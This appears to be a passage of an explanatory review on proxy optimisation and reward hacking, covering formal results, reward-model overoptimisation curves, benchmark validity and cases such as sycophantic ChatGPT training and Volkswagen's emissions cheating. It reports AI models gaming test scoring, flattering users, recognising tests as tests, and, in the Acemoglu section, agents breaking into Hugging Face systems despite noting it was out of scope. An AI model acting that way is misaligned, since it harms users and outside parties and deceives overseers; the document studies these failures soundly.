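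Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles at a final state, every omitted feature has reached its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. They also prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level if people value extra amounts of each feature less and less relative to the resources it takes, and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. In the table the loss is limited because the features can't usefully fall below zero.

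The theorem assumes that the optimiser never stops, that the proxy never changes and that the features compete for resources. If a measured feature and an omitted one rise together, as speed and survival apparently did in emergency departments, the omission may do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the optimiser can avoid the damage by holding the omitted features constant. People can also prevent it by repeatedly replacing the proxy with the features they currently care about most, but only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, without those conditions, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

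Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric fits this result best, because its formula counted reactions and comments but not whether seeing the posts left people better off.

A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at that stage, the agent may earn the most by staying there for ever. Although reaching the goal earns a large reward, the agent must then spend a long time earning nothing before it can try again. Token leaderboards are the closest match because they rewarded programmers for using a tool rather than for what they made with it.

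### Paying for one task out of several

The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model pushes the proxy as far as it will go, but an employer can choose how hard to push by setting how much of a worker's pay depends on the measure. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how strong that incentive should be when a job has several tasks and some are hard to measure. They wanted to explain why so many employers with good, objective measures of output, and workers who respond strongly to bonuses, still pay fixed wages.

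The answer depends on whether the tasks compete. Economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, and complements when it makes it less costly. Suppose a worker spends *m* hours on a measured task and *u* hours on an unmeasured one. The cost to her of one more hour is

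measured task: *m* + 0.5*u*

unmeasured task: *u* + 0.5*m*

She adds hours to each task until the burden of another hour equals what she gets from it. She gets 6 points of satisfaction per hour from the unmeasured task, and the employer sets the reward for the measured one. An hour of measured work is worth 1 to the employer, and an hour of unmeasured work is worth 3.

| Reward per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Total hours | Value to the employer |
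|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A stronger bonus makes the worker work longer and triples her measured output, but the employer gets less. This happens even though the measure in this example has no error and the worker does nothing dishonest. An employer who can't measure the other task may therefore do better with a weak bonus or a fixed wage, as long as the worker is willing to do some of that task anyway. If the tasks are independent, the bonus doesn't change the hours she spends on the unmeasured task, and if they are complements, it increases them.

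The result is a reason to weaken an incentive, and measuring the same task more accurately would not be a substitute for doing so. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, with the developer as employer and the model as worker. The comparison is looser there because a model doesn't tire, but limits on training and answer length can also make tasks compete. The case in this reference that best fits the result is the eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling follow-up appointments.

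### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a completely safe, or "unhackable", proxy as one where raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected value of the goal. A proxy is hackable if it and the goal rank at least one pair of policies (rules for how an agent behaves) in opposite orders.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of them, so the robot can never raise the proxy by switching to a set of rooms that the owner values less.

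This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. They score 0.6 and 0.5 on the proxy, but are worth 0.6 and 1.5 to the owner. An agent that can vary its behaviour continuously can always trade a little of what the proxy measures for a lot of what it omits.

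Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for environments with a finite number of situations and actions. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy in the same order as the goal, which makes it as hard to specify as the goal, or give every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, are considered, because these sets still allow small continuous changes in policy.

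No real optimiser searches every policy. A training run passes through a limited number of versions of a model, and a company may choose among fifty. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that differ in what they do has an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the goal. But a designer still has to find this proxy, usually before knowing which policies the training will reach.

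The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues accept. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it underrates are ones that training would never reach. For example, they note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition. It covers only proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy value is worse for the goal than the reference policy. This is closer to what most developers need to know, which is whether optimisation will leave them worse off than when they started.

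Skalse and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often harm occurs. It best fits the SimpleQA results, where o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy despite making far more errors.

### Measuring the over-optimisation of reward models

The turning point for a particular reward model can't be worked out from theorems, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have required a huge number of ratings, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

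They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they give way to losses. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gains disappear at twice that distance. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers, and the gold score returns to its starting point only at about 200 billion. In practice, it is therefore hard to over-optimise far with best-of-*n*. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit,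 though it needed much more distance for the same gain and reached a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them further. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but over-optimisation did not begin any sooner. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

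"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes α partly to the regressional mechanism and β mostly to the extremal one. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the proxy was trained on, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. If the proxy's errors were only normal, independent noise, the gold score would never fall.

This seems to conflict with Kwa and colleagues' finding that reward models look light-tailed. They think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the goal, since answers that exploit the proxy may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. If the cause is that the errors depend on the goal, checking a reward model for heavy tails would miss an important source of harm.

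Later work has extended the curves to newer methods and models. Some developers now train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a new law that accounts for how much comparison data the proxy was trained on. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

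The gold model makes these experiments possible, but it also means the curves leave out any gap between raters' choices and what is good for users. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can. The curves best fit the ChatGPT update of April 2025, though some of its flattery may have come from users' own preference for agreement, which the gold model leaves out.

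## How the cases compare and whether better measures are the answer

The formal results describe what happens to a goal once somebody optimises a proxy hard enough, but not whether that person knows the proxy is failing or how anyone else would find out. The eight cases differ widely on both. The table gives the main mechanism for each case, though most cases involved more than one.

| Case | Who raised which proxy | Main mechanism | Intended? | How it came to light | Repair tried |
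|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Developers: share of right answers | Causal: guessing adds points without adding knowledge | No sign of it | Researchers counted errors separately | Points off for wrong answers |
| Program tests | Developers and models: share of tasks passed | Causal; adversarial when a model interferes with the scoring | Mostly not, but o3 recognised that one plan went against the user's wishes | Maintainers reviewed patches; METR checked models' runs | Private tasks with maintainers' own criteria |
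| Social media feeds | Platforms: predicted engagement | Regressional: selecting for reactions also selects for anger | Engagement yes, harm apparently not | Facebook's data scientists; a survey of Twitter users | No weight for angry reactions; limits for teenagers |
| ChatGPT update | OpenAI: users' ratings, among other rewards | Probably extremal: training magnified a slight taste for agreement | No | Users complained | Withdrawal; release tests for sycophancy |
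| Four-hour limit | Hospitals: share of patients who left in time | Partly adversarial, but shorter waits also saved lives | Some gaming was deliberate | Inspections; a spike in departures near the limit | Lower thresholds; proposals for other measures |
| Token counts | Employees: their own AI use | Adversarial | Some wasted tokens on purpose | Employees told reporters; bills rose | Closed leaderboards; spending limits |
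| Diesel cars | Carmakers: low emissions in the laboratory | Adversarial at Volkswagen; causal where makers tuned cars to the test | Yes at Volkswagen; courts disagree about others | Researchers measured exhaust on the road | A road test; checks on cars in use |
| Safety of AI models | Developers: refusal rates and safety scores | Causal: blanket caution or general ability can raise them | No sign of it among developers | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous; comparison with capability scores | Scoring the answer's safety; searches of transcripts |

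### Deception, delay and cause

Whether anyone meant to deceive matters most when choosing a repair. OpenAI did not want to flatter its users into bad decisions, so it began withdrawing the update within days of the complaints. Volkswagen answered early questions with a recall that did little, and more laboratory tests would not have exposed its cheating. Investigators have to test a dishonest optimiser somewhere it does not expect, as the West Virginia researchers did. However, the legal tuning of other diesels suggests that intent is a poor guide to the size of the harm.

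The problems went unnoticed for anywhere from days to years. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in its answers, but nobody can trace a heart attack to one car's exhaust, and Volkswagen sold the affected diesels in the United States for about seven years. Fast feedback helps only if it is about the goal. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reached OpenAI sooner than complaints did, and training on them probably contributed to the flattery.

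The gap between proxy and goal did the least damage where raising the proxy also achieved part of the goal. A designer can check for this in advance by asking what would happen if someone raised the proxy purely for the reward. A doctor who moves a patient just before the four-hour limit to avoid a fine may still spare her a harmful delay. A programmer who has an agent build a prototype only to throw it away achieves nothing, because high token use accompanies good work but doesn't cause it. The answer can also depend on how the proxy is raised. A hospital that keeps patients in ambulances outside meets the same four-hour limit without shortening anyone's wait.

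### What each kind of repair leaves unfixed

Changing the scoring is the easiest fix when the problem is a formula the designer controls. Facebook apparently lost no engagement when it stopped counting angry reactions. But a new formula can't give a model an ability it lacks, and models told about a penalty for errors still could not identify their wrong answers well enough.

A new measure helps most when it penalises the easiest way of raising the old one. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tend to have worse scores for over-refusal. A developer who tracks both will notice if a model has only become more cautious. New measures can also repeat the errors of existing ones. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format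 (such as multiple choice, or marking by a language model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject, so benchmarks with the same kind of grader may all repeat its bias.

An audit applies a more demanding measure to a small sample to find out how far the routine one has drifted. Three cars were enough to raise suspicion of Volkswagen, but smaller gaps take larger samples to detect, and METR's estimate had a wide margin of error because it used few human-written patches. Audits also become less useful once people optimise for them, as carmakers could after Europe made the road test a condition of approval.

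Hiding or rotating the test prevents memorisation, but it also stops outsiders from finding faulty tasks and makes scores harder to compare over time. It doesn't help if a model can recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that sceptics are often reasonable to replace a benchmark that AI systems have beaten, even though people sometimes accuse them of moving the goalposts. His reason is that a benchmark for intelligence is only a proxy, and a system that passes without general intelligence has exposed a flaw in the benchmark.

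Weakening the incentive reduces gaming, but it can also reduce the benefit, as hospitals shortened waits partly because they faced fines. Neth considers a compromise in which people optimise a proxy until the goal starts to suffer, then stop and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have another cause. A hospital whose death rate rises during a flu epidemic can't conclude that its waiting-time target has failed.

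Asking the people affected reveals harms they notice, such as an unpleasant feed, but not harms they can't perceive or harms they enjoy. For example, people whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel rated its answers more highly. The other person in the quarrel was also affected, but no rating system collects that person's view.

Philosophers also disagree about this repair. According to Ohnesorge's *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (2025), a growing number of them think that measures of value-laden concepts can be both scientifically successful and politically legitimate if every value judgement behind them matches the values of the people concerned. Ohnesorge argues that they have not justified the basic premise of this view. In practice, consulting patients in the emergency departments would not settle which measure to use, because a patient with a sprained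 wrist may prefer a low average wait while a patient with sepsis needs a guarantee against very long ones.

### Whether metrics crowd out values

All these repairs depend on people still knowing what they want. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that metrics can change this. Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, or still forming, meets a simplified version of them and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it. Nguyen describes two people on a European holiday who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

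Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News & World Report. Sociologists found that before the rankings, students compared schools with different missions, such as corporate law or social activism, and often reflected on what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most students seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. Schools that kept a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Nguyen sees value capture in the students, but the schools may have kept their values and simply responded to incentives.

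That distinction rules out several of the eight cases. A programmer who wastes tokens to protect her job knows that the work is worthless, and Volkswagen's engineers did not believe that a good laboratory result meant clean air. Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where people still describe their original value in the same words but use a metric to judge whether they have achieved it. OpenAI's decision to release the flattering update is a closer match, because the company still wanted to help its users but relied mainly on test results to judge whether it was doing so. It could also have been an ordinary misjudgement, and we can't tell which from one decision.

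Nguyen accepts some uses of proxies. If someone counts her steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier and stops counting if she doesn't, she is still in control of her values. Shopify's head of engineering used token counts in a similar way, as a reason to ask people what they were building.

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in value capture but points out that a proxy can help people act when their real values are too complicated to measure. The question is then how much maximising the proxy costs, and Neth defines two losses. For the social media feed in the previous section, they are:

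ideal loss = best possible value − value at the proxy's maximum = 20 − 14.1 = 5.9

actual loss = starting value − value at the proxy's maximum = 16 − 14.1 = 1.9

Measuring and pursuing everything of value would be worthwhile if it cost less than 5.9. If it cost more, the company would still do better to leave the feed alone than to maximise the proxy. Even full optimisation would have improved a feed that started at 12.

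Neth proves that if entirely losing some feature the proxy omits would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. A university department that counts publications meets this condition if no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing the significance of its present work. The result largely supports Nguyen, though a proxy may do no harm if nobody optimises it too hard. Like the earlier theorem about omitted features, Neth's result does not cover cases such as the four-hour limit, where the measured and omitted features improved together.

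### Rankings that survive a new test

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks have driven progress because their rankings of models are much more reliable than their scores. He still accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world.

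The best evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had spent almost a decade competing on the same two sets of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and many had tuned their models on the test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning, ranked 64th on both the original and new ImageNet test sets.

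The size of each fall is also informative. On CIFAR-10, the new scores closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model with 90% accuracy on the original ImageNet test would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%, so a lead of 5 points grows to more than 8. Newer models lost the least on the new images, whereas they should have lost the most if they had improved only by adapting to the old ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

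Hardt's group then built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, by choosing pictures from a noisy web crawl based on the text around them. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that well-known model designs ranked in the same order on both collections.

FrontierCode results for current models are a small confirmation, since only SWE-2 and Grok 4.7, of the five models compared earlier, changed places on the harder version. But a rebuilt test keeps the original scoring rule, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the rule rewards the right thing. A new set of SimpleQA questions scored only on accuracy would probably still favour the model that guesses more.

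Hardt himself thinks that rankings have become less reliable for language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because it has had more practice at the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination and do not consider it malpractice, but it still distorts comparisons. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. Rankings from different benchmarks then agree much more closely, and Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect agreement within a family of models.

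An apparent advance can disappear when models are given the same preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares a mathematics model with versions that developers had trained further for reasoning. The trained versions led by 27 points on average. The researchers then gave every model one question with its answer and let it practise on the test questions without answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. The lead almost vanished, although versions that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept an advantage. This suggests the original model already had much of the ability. Customers who use the models without this extra practice would still see the 27-point difference.

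Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because adding new models can reverse the order of two existing ones even though neither has changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and the benchmark adds up their places, with the lowest total winning. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. Now add two weaker models that both finish between B and A on the third task and below both on the other two. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B wins.

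A ranking also can't show that any of the models is good enough. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that Hardt's side is defending one use of a benchmark score while the critics are attacking another. Developers use a benchmark as a compass to find improvements, and if it misleads them, they usually lose only some work. Regulators need a certificate that a product is fit for use, and if that is wrong, the harm falls on other people. A laboratory test could have correctly identified the cleaner of two diesels and still approved both when neither was clean on the road.

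### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark used as a certificate needs what psychologists call construct validity, which means that its score is evidence about the ability or quality in its name. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how often researchers try to establish this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and used keyword filtering, screening by a language model and human checks to narrow them down to 445. Each of these papers introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and 29 experts assessed them.

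Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

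These figures describe what papers report, so they don't mean that the other 46.6% of benchmarks are invalid. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including several in the coding case. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

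Desai and colleagues tested validity more directly by asking whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. After excluding eight benchmarks with technical problems, they found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, possibly because some are faulty or because a word such as "bias" covers several different things.

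BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models, but it agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. A better score could therefore reflect better reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that some safety scores rise with capability.

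### Simpler measures or more inquiry

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that agents learn these behaviours through reinforcement learning on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and benchmark scores. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Acemoglu also suspects that retraining an entire general-purpose model for each new task distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can know for sure. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

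The cases only partly support this. Token counts were among the simplest measures and the easiest to inflate, while FrontierCode became harder to game by adding complicated checks. Confining a system also doesn't prevent it from gaming a measure. The software in Volkswagen's cars had a very narrow job and still cheated on emissions tests. Confinement can limit the damage, since a legal assistant without access to outside systems can't break into them. But its developer would still need a proxy for good legal advice, and users' approval would still reward flattery.

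Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco want oversight to rely less on measurement and more on learning and inquiry. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), they argue that evaluators work under the same competitive pressures as the companies they assess, and that models learn to "perform for the test". A school has to understand an exam before it can teach to it, but a training algorithm can adapt a model to a benchmark without anyone understanding how. This description is fair when the benchmark, or a similar grader, supplies the reward in training. It is less accurate when developers use a benchmark only to compare finished models, because people then decide what to do about the results.

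People found many of the failures in the table by investigating directly. Inspectors found patients waiting in ambulances, and maintainers read patches that had passed every test. But measurements often made the findings convincing. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen had readings from portable instruments, whereas OpenAI's testers had only an impression, and the company overruled them.

Inquiry also depends on access. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, for example, rested partly on material that the public could not see.
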